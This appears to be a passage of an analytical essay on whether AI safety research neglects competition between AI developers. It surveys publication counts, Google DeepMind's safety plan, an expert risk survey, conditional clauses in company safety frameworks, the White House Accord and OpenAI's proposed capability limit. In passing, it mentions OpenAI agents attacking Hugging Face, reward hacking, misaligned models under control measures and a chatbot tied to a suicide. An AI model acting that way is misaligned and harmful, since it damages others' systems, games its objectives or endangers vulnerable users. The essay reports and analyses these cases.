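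Silva designed the count to test a different neglect claim, that AI safety research ignores racism against Black people. None of the 2,182 abstracts names a Black community, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy AI. AI companies and safety institutes describe these dangers as central, yet they are about as scarce at these conferences as governance is. This complicates both neglect claims, because a subject can evidently have powerful supporters and still hardly appear there.

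In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, putting each in the single category that fitted best. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. None was about multi-agent safety. DeepMind had published research on how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues found nothing that dealt specifically with the safety of those interactions.

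Those figures are now out of date, and one gap has closed quickly. The count also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI, meaning methods that limit the harm a model can do even if its goals are bad. By 2025 such methods were one of Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Delaney and colleagues were less hopeful about multi-agent safety, which they expected to progress slowly without outside money or effort. Two years after their count ended, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

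In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) covered journals as well as conferences. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They screened almost 2,800 papers and kept 383, all found by November 2023. They sorted these into eight types of risk, none of which was competition. From most to least common, the types were noise and outliers in data, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control over a system, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing conditions, and undesirable behaviour.

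Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued against a different narrow view of the field, that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They found that most of the work resembles ordinary engineering, such as making a classifier reliable when its data contains errors. This makes it harder to argue that researchers neglected competition because they were preoccupied with distant catastrophes.

### What the counts could not find

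| | Ten conferences | Three companies | Mostly peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 2,182 | 80 | 383 |
| Largest category | Interpretability | Human feedback | Noise and outliers |
| Interactions between AI systems | 19 papers | No papers | No category |
| Competition between developers | No category | No category | No category |

The last row matters most for the neglect claim. None of the researchers had a category for competition, so none could have reported how many papers covered it. Multi-agent safety is a poor substitute, because research on it could double without showing why companies shorten their tests. It covers what happens when AI systems interact, for example when two pricing programs learn to keep prices high. A company with no rivals can have that problem among its own agents, and all the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

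The definitions also excluded such work. Delaney and colleagues counted research on building AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks", and explicitly left out technical work that supports governance and research on the setting in which AI operates. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called almost the same two categories, misuse and accidents, incomplete five years earlier. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe algorithms. That rule would have excluded a study of how executives choose a release date, even if its findings were important for safety.

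Silva chose a narrow definition because it matches the risks that trigger action under AI companies' own safety policies. It leaves out the systemic risks that a well-known international report on AI safety includes. This choice greatly changes which papers count as safety research. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier used a broader definition to classify papers from many of the same conferences. Of 1,882 papers they called safety, Silva's model classified only 27% as safety and 63% as reliability or general machine learning.

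Much of the research on institutions is classed as ethics rather than safety. The ethics class contains 183 papers on governance and law, nearly nine times as many as the 21 in the safety class's policy category, and another 178 on auditing. Most of this work probably concerns discrimination, privacy and similar harms, not races between developers. Still, the 21 policy papers are only a small fraction of the research on AI governance at these conferences.

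Classification errors also distort the small categories most. When a second language model repeated part of the classification, the two models agreed on a paper's general subject about 85% of the time. If the first model misclassified only 1% of the safety papers, 22 papers would be in the wrong category, which is more than the whole policy category contains. Such errors would not change the finding that these subjects are rare, but they would make the exact figures unreliable.

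Silva's count also depends on where people publish, because it left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. The 2016 paper was a preprint, the 2019 article appeared on a legal website, and Armstrong and colleagues first released their race model as a technical report. A count like Silva's would have missed all three even if it had covered their years. Economists and political scientists who study AI races mostly write for others in their own fields.

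So the counts support a limited version of the neglect claim. Researchers who publish at machine learning conferences or from inside the leading companies have written very little about competition under the heading of safety. How much people have written about it elsewhere is still unknown.

### Where Google DeepMind drew the line

A research plan can also openly set competition aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. Its 30 authors include Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 article and has since joined the company. The paper divides the risks into four areas.

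| Area | Meaning | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | No, because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most severe cases |
| Structural risks | Harm from many people, organisations or systems that a change in any one of them would not have prevented | No, because remedies often need new norms or institutions |

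The fourth definition is the one-agent test, which here marks what the plan will not cover. Shah and colleagues say that structural risks are a much bigger category than the others, that each structural risk tends to need its own remedy, and that an AI developer is badly placed to provide one. They place most of the multi/multi failures that Critch and Krueger described in this category. They also argue that their technical work will help indirectly, because a government can require AI models to respect a loosely worded standard only if engineers know how to train a model to do so.

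This is a reasonable way to limit a technical paper that already runs to well over a hundred pages, but it is less convincing as an account of what a company can do. Google DeepMind is one of the few organisations whose release dates put pressure on the others, and it can change those dates without a new institution. In Gan's model, one company's caution alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A company could have made a harm a good deal less likely, even if it can truthfully say that changing its behaviour alone would not have prevented it.

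Shah and colleagues call for wide agreement on standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures", and they warn that such pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk of severe mistakes. Their examples of structural risk include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a gradual loss of human control, and AI that makes attacks harder to trace, but not a race between AI developers. They later restrict the category to harms whose causes build up so slowly that there is, in principle, plenty of time to act. Two companies hurrying to release rival models within the same month would satisfy the one-agent test but might not meet the restriction to slow-building harms.

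Researchers at Google DeepMind have since given more attention to groups of AI systems. "Distributional AGI Safety", a December 2025 paper co-written by Sébastien Krier, a core contributor to the earlier plan, argues that general intelligence may first emerge from many less capable agents that divide up work and trade with each other. It proposes running such agents in closed markets, with audits and records of each agent's reputation. It also makes part of the neglect claim, observing that safety research has mostly dealt with individual systems. But it does not propose regulating the market in which Google competes with OpenAI.

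A much larger group made a similar distinction in 2026. After a meeting in Singapore in May, more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers from 13 countries contributed to a list of priorities for technical safety research, leaving out policy research. They put more emphasis than the year before on preparing society for AI failures, and they recommended testing groups of agents together. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They also concluded that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them, but they left the study of those incentives to others.

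### Other reasons for a low count

Much of the imbalance may exist because models are easier to study than companies. A graduate student can download a model, attack it thousands of times in a weekend and report a success rate. The same student would need internal emails or executives willing to talk to find out whether a company released a model early because it feared a rival. The student would then have to persuade conference reviewers, who mostly judge algorithms, that a set of interviews was a contribution. About 1% of the safety papers in Silva's count studied people in any way, compared with about 10% of the ethics papers.

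Commercial incentives probably also influence which safety research companies do. Delaney and colleagues say that safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful, so its popularity is unsurprising. A study showing that a company had cut its testing for fear of a competitor would not make the company's products more useful. It could also damage the company's reputation and might be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Companies may still do such research privately, but a count of publications would not include it.

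The best defence of the imbalance is that it reflects a sensible division of labour. Machine learning researchers know how to change models, while economists, lawyers and political scientists know more about changing incentives. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left policy to others on roughly these grounds, and the 2019 article called for social scientists to join the field without asking engineers to leave their own work.

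Some researchers have worked on accidents as well as on misuse or competition. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped write a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI with Dafoe and others. In 2019 Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published a paper on how competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety and how the companies might cooperate instead. Steinhardt and John Schulman, another co-author of the 2016 paper, named competition as a source of design flaws in the 2021 list of unsolved problems. Dafoe co-wrote formal models of AI races before moving to Google DeepMind.

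But a division of labour works only if both halves get done, and hardly anyone has studied how AI companies decide that a model is ready to release, or how their rivals' plans affect that decision. Economists have modelled races and experimenters have tested volunteers. Studying the companies' decisions would require understanding both the tests a model has to pass and the organisation that runs them. Engineers may regard this as governance research, and governance researchers may lack the access or the technical knowledge. Neither the official investigation of the Tempe crash nor METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in covered the subject.

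The paper counts don't show whether a 2% share is too small. A few dozen good papers may be enough to design a rule that every developer has to follow. But if most technical work will go unused until such a rule exists, the next researcher would achieve more by working on the rule than by writing the 762nd paper on interpretability.

### Was it the 2016 paper?

Silva's figures don't show the pattern that would be expected if "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had steered the field, with researchers concentrating on its five problems and avoiding the subjects it set aside.

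| Subject | Place in the 2016 paper | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Set aside, under transparency | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Mostly set aside, under security and abuse | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | One of the five problems | 113 |
| Policy and governance | Set aside | 21 |

More than half of the safety papers are on interpretability or red-teaming, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) largely omitted. Chris Olah, one of its two lead authors, became best known for work on interpretability. Omission from the paper therefore doesn't explain why interpretability research flourished and research on competition did not. The obvious candidate is that experiments on a model are easy to run.

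The comparison is rough because Silva's scheme puts distributional shift mostly under reliability, which the table excludes, so some work that follows from the 2016 paper is missing. Some work on alignment training also continues the paper's research on reward hacking. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh does include reliability. Of its eight types of risk, unsafe exploration ranks fifth and changing conditions seventh, although some research on unfamiliar data is counted under noise and outliers, the largest type. They found that the number of publications had grown since 2016, but they attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning, which would have happened without the 2016 paper.

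The focus on single systems also predates the 2016 paper. Critch and Krueger observe that the paper's research directions do not directly address AI that serves several parties. They make the same criticism, in the same words, of a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That agenda came from the more speculative tradition whose extreme scenarios the 2016 paper avoided. That two such different groups made the same omission suggests a common cause, perhaps that both wanted problems they could state precisely. Critch and Krueger do not accuse the 2016 paper of misdirecting anyone.

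The paper's influence is clearest in how people classify research. Delaney and colleagues list it among the main sources for their categories, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it as a starting point for their search. The paper helped form ideas about what belongs to AI safety, and those ideas influenced what both groups could count. This could matter beyond bibliographies if funders and hiring committees use similar categories. But a label may change only where a piece of work is listed, since someone who studies AI races can call the work governance and continue it.

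Citation histories could provide better evidence. A historian could match researchers who cited the 2016 paper in its first two years with similar researchers who did not, and compare what each group studied before and after June 2016. If the framing drew people away from incentives and institutions, the early citers should have moved further from those topics. But prior preferences could also explain such a difference, since people who already preferred to work on single systems would have been more likely to cite the paper. Funding records might avoid this problem. If a foundation adopted the five problems as its criteria, the proposals it received just before and just after the change would make a fairer comparison.

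Testimony would also help, and a little already exists. By Olah's account, the paper was meant to build consensus. A list that does so may make other problems look less reasonable, which is the most plausible way for the framing to have done harm. However, Olah was describing an effort to get safety taken seriously at all, when there was hardly any research on competition for the paper to displace. The people to ask are those who later wanted to study competition between AI companies and were told by a supervisor, reviewer or funder that it was not AI safety. Critch and Krueger report no such case, and none appears in the three counts.

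## How experts, companies and governments treat competitive pressure

AI safety researchers have published little on competition between developers, but experts surveyed about AI risks now rate it among the most serious. Some leading companies agree that it is dangerous, and have written rules that let them relax their own safeguards if a rival is less careful. Neither companies nor governments have yet done much to reduce competitive pressure.

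### How experts rate competition

In late 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They published the 75 replies in 2021. The survey described five scenarios: a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, a takeover by systems that seek influence, a gradual drift towards goals that are easy to measure, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed widely about which was most likely. Competition could contribute to any of the five, but the survey did not list it as a separate option, so it did not measure how much competition worried respondents.

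Five years later, a much larger survey did list competitive pressure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's scores and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

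For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The severity score is the average level, weighted by the points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points gets a score of 2.55.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 under the "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. It tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

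| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to rate severity by whichever type of harm was worst, so a financial loss above $100 billion would qualify even if nobody died. The 16.6% is therefore not comparable with the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model of a race, which concerns a much worse disaster.

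Two risks on the list resemble accidents as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined them in 2016. The definition of misalignment includes reward hacking, and "lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail when conditions vary, a problem similar to distributional shift. Neither was among the five most severe risks, so both must have scored 3.44 or lower. With mitigations, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from lack of robustness was between 5% and 10%.

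Experts rated catastrophe about as likely from competition as from misalignment. Different people rated each risk, because experts scored only the risks they claimed to know about. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, 125 in misalignment and 127 in robustness. People who choose to study a danger may be the ones who fear it most. When all 272 could pick up to three worries from the whole list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. These results therefore don't show that experts now fear competition more than accidents.

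Only nine of these experts worked at a frontier AI company, so few have seen firsthand how one decides to release a model. One expert predicted that firms would release models they knew were likely to do great harm, because the car and chemical industries had behaved that way before. That may be right, but like Kroll and colleagues' argument, it infers how AI companies will behave from how other industries have behaved.

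### Counting a cause beside its effects

A race between developers causes harm mainly by leading one of them to release a system that then misbehaves, breaks down or helps a criminal. Each of those outcomes has its own entry on the list. Suppose a company skips a month of tests to beat a rival, and a misaligned model that the tests would have caught causes $200 billion in losses. An expert could count those losses under competitive dynamics, misalignment or both.

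The experts' written comments show that they disagreed about whether a cause's score should include the harms that follow from it. One raised their scores for competition after deciding that severe scenarios "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its harms were "better captured by follow-on risks". A third called governance failure a direct cause of racing and put its chance of leading to catastrophe at 40%. The causes on the list would have scored about as high as all their effects combined if everyone had followed the first expert, and close to zero if everyone had followed the second.

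In a comment, one expert classified a teenager's suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT, under competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition is a major reason chatbots say whatever keeps people talking. The death could also be classified under overreliance on AI or exposure to toxic content.

Saeri and colleagues chose a list of risk categories designed to be mutually exclusive, but they acknowledge that some of the risks overlap or interact. They also warn that the separate probabilities do not show the likelihood of at least one catastrophe.

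Many of the same disasters may be counted in the figures for both competition and misalignment, so the ranking is a poor guide to which matters more. This overlap doesn't undermine 16.6% as an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in which racing plays a part. A better survey would have respondents estimate how much the total risk would fall if developers had no rivals but the technology stayed the same, and how much it would fall if the rivalry continued but every system did what its developer intended.

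The ratings with mitigations come closer to this, since they assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. In those ratings, the chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, to 7%. Its high starting point can't fully explain the drop, since power centralisation started higher and fell less. Perhaps experts think racing is fairly easy to restrain. One suggested that AI developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company, but was less confident about rivalry between countries.

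But the survey deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one respondent may have imagined a rule about reporting incidents and another a treaty. The reductions also overlap, so the 10 points taken off competition and the eight taken off misalignment may largely count the same prevented disasters.

The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks, alongside governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is in tension with Google DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks out of its technical safety plan. Saeri and colleagues recognise that a developer that slows down bears the full competitive disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit, and they conclude that voluntary action will not be enough.

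The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments and treats competitive pressure partly as a market failure. Competition rewards a company for speed, while much of the harm from a poorly tested system falls on outsiders. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned this kind of externality in passing. The 2026 report does not recommend particular policies, so governments can accept its account of the problem without committing to a remedy.

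### What large companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the Delphi study's team, examined whether companies publicly mention the same 24 risks. It covered 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each. The sample was the top 100 companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded passages that acknowledged a risk, and people checked the results.

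None of the top 100 companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, while 41% acknowledged discrimination and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. An estimated 0.9% of the top 1,000 acknowledged competitive dynamics. That estimate comes from a single company, which counts as nine companies because it was in the random half of the sample.

Thirteen of the top 100 companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, but none acknowledged competitive dynamics. This omission is more significant than the same omission by a company outside the AI race, such as a supermarket chain.

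Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier study of American annual filings, in which companies that discussed AI risks wrote mostly about legal and competitive concerns. Many were presumably warning shareholders that a rival might use AI better and take their customers. Firms that choose what to disclose tend to report such risks to themselves and leave out the danger they help create for other people when competition leads to unsafe products.

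People inside these companies may have thought about the problem despite the omission. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, had warned in their 2025 safety plan that competitive pressure could erode safety. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which are not listed on a stock exchange. These are some of the companies whose behaviour matters most to the race, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written about it at length.

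Saeri and colleagues want rules that specify which AI risks each company must report, depending on its sector and whether it develops AI or only uses it. They take encouragement from Britain, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies after the government made them report emissions in their annual reports. But a company can measure its emissions, whereas it can acknowledge that an AI race exists without committing itself to anything. It would be more useful for developers to report how long they tested each model and whether they moved a launch date after a rival's announcement.

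### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards each capability requires. Three companies have included clauses about what happens if other developers are less careful.

| Framework and version | What the clause allows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
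| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. |

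OpenAI's last condition is meant to avoid what the framework calls "a race to the bottom on safety". It sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. If every other company had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

The case for such clauses is that once a dangerous system is available, a second one adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unprotected model. If every other company has stricter rules, the criminal may just use that model.

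The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poorly tested system has a 5% chance a year of causing a disaster. If a second company releases an equally risky system, and the two fail independently, the yearly chance of at least one disaster rises to almost 10%, so the second release adds nearly as much risk as the first. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three areas. Two of them, biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, are mostly about misuse. The third is AI that improves itself, where a rival's unsafe system is a poor reason to release another.

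Conditional rules can also support cooperation. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to copy their rivals' caution as well as their recklessness. A company that knows its rivals will match its behaviour has less to gain from cutting corners. But the clauses from OpenAI and Anthropic only describe when a company may do less on safety, while Google DeepMind's wording suggests that it would be more willing to adopt costly protections if others did too.

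In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Time magazine reported the change under the headline "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge".

Anthropic itself cites its rivals' behaviour as a reason for changing a safety rule, which is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the official findings on the Tempe crash or the Hugging Face break-in. It doesn't show that competitive pressure caused a failure, since nobody has traced a particular harm to the change. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, which earns money from better models and so would have had a reason to want a looser promise even without competitors.

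### Amodei's two races

Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper and now Anthropic's chief executive, considers it unrealistic to stop AI development or slow it substantially, as he wrote in the January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In Amodei's view, if one company stopped, others would reach the same capabilities almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Amodei also expects the commercial race to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the danger that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes.

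The essay proposes separate remedies for the race between countries and the race between companies. Export controls on chips would hold back authoritarian states for a few years, and democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully. Shared laws and industry standards would restrain companies within democracies.

These are structural remedies, and Amodei now treats competition as a cause of the kind of failure that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributed to objectives and learning. The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the plan some support, because a leader in that model can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But a national lead doesn't by itself ensure caution. Several American companies racing each other could quickly use it up, so the plan needs the laws at least as much as the export controls.

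The claim that stopping is futile also comes from someone whose company would lose a lot by stopping, and it is partly self-fulfilling. If the head of each leading company believes the others will never slow down, each has a reason to keep going, even if all would have accepted a joint limit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to a Reuters report of December 2026, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", the six agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what standard the auditors will apply.

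The Accord does follow one piece of advice from the 2019 article, to change everyone's behaviour together. Each of the six signatories must pay for an audit, so none falls behind the others by doing so. But an audit is a small burden compared with a six-month delay, and Gan's model suggests that the agreement will leave the pace of the race unchanged. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have not signed, so the Accord does not ease the pressure on a company that fears them more than its American rivals.

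Audits could still supply some of the missing evidence about competition. An auditor with access to test results and internal messages could find out whether managers shortened an evaluation because a rival was about to launch. Whether anyone else outside the company learns this depends on what the standards require the auditor to publish.

### A limit on capability

OpenAI has gone further, asking for an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, The Decoder reported. On 22 November Pachocki published an essay with a more specific plan, under which companies would agree not to cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

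Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with a post called "People must remain in control of the future". As Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they want the limits to depend on how far AI exceeds human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Such a system need not have a design fault, so this danger falls outside the 2016 definition of an accident.

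Pachocki's reason for wanting an agreement is close to the one-agent test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports his view that the labs genuinely want to slow down, but that a lab that slowed down alone might hand control of the technology to whoever did not. Firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same problem. However, a company that intended to keep racing might also say it would slow down if others did.

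There is some evidence that OpenAI is sincere. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If so, the pause weakens any claim that competition leaves a leading company no choice but to continue, although a temporary stop is much easier to accept than a permanent limit.

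### Choosing the measure

Pachocki proposes to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is measured before the later stages of its training. For each fragment of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual continuation. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations.

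OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. In perplexity, this is a fall from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. Ability increased greatly over this small range, so a limit based on loss would have to be precise. It would also depend on the test, because one company's code may be more predictable than another's.

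Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientific officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures but pointed out that each company measures on its own code, so nobody can compare the results directly. He also objected that the measure does not capture what models learn later. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would treat them alike, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

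Kaplan worries more that companies unable to improve the first stage of training any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes Anthropic as calling possibly "a more dangerous path". As with the cleaning robot, this would be an example of Goodhart's law, because companies would meet the limit while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen limit on the race could cause more of the accidents that the 2016 paper described.

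The companies also differ on who should check. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays names an outside verifier, while Kaplan, in reply, raises the possibility of evaluators who work inside the labs, which Fudenberg and Koh also suggested. An outside body could also keep one secret set of test texts and run every company's models on it. That would make the scores comparable, but it would not stop companies from gaining capability by other means. Anthropic prefers to track several measures, which would be harder to get around but also harder to turn into a single limit that everyone accepts.

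Companies may need a government's help even if they agree on a measure. Competition law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back better products, so a deal to do so could conflict with it. A government could permit the agreement or impose the limit itself, and only governments could extend it to developers in countries that have not joined. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and says policy needs to keep up with the technology. By 7 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their scores, but Pachocki was still asking for an agreement on where to stop.
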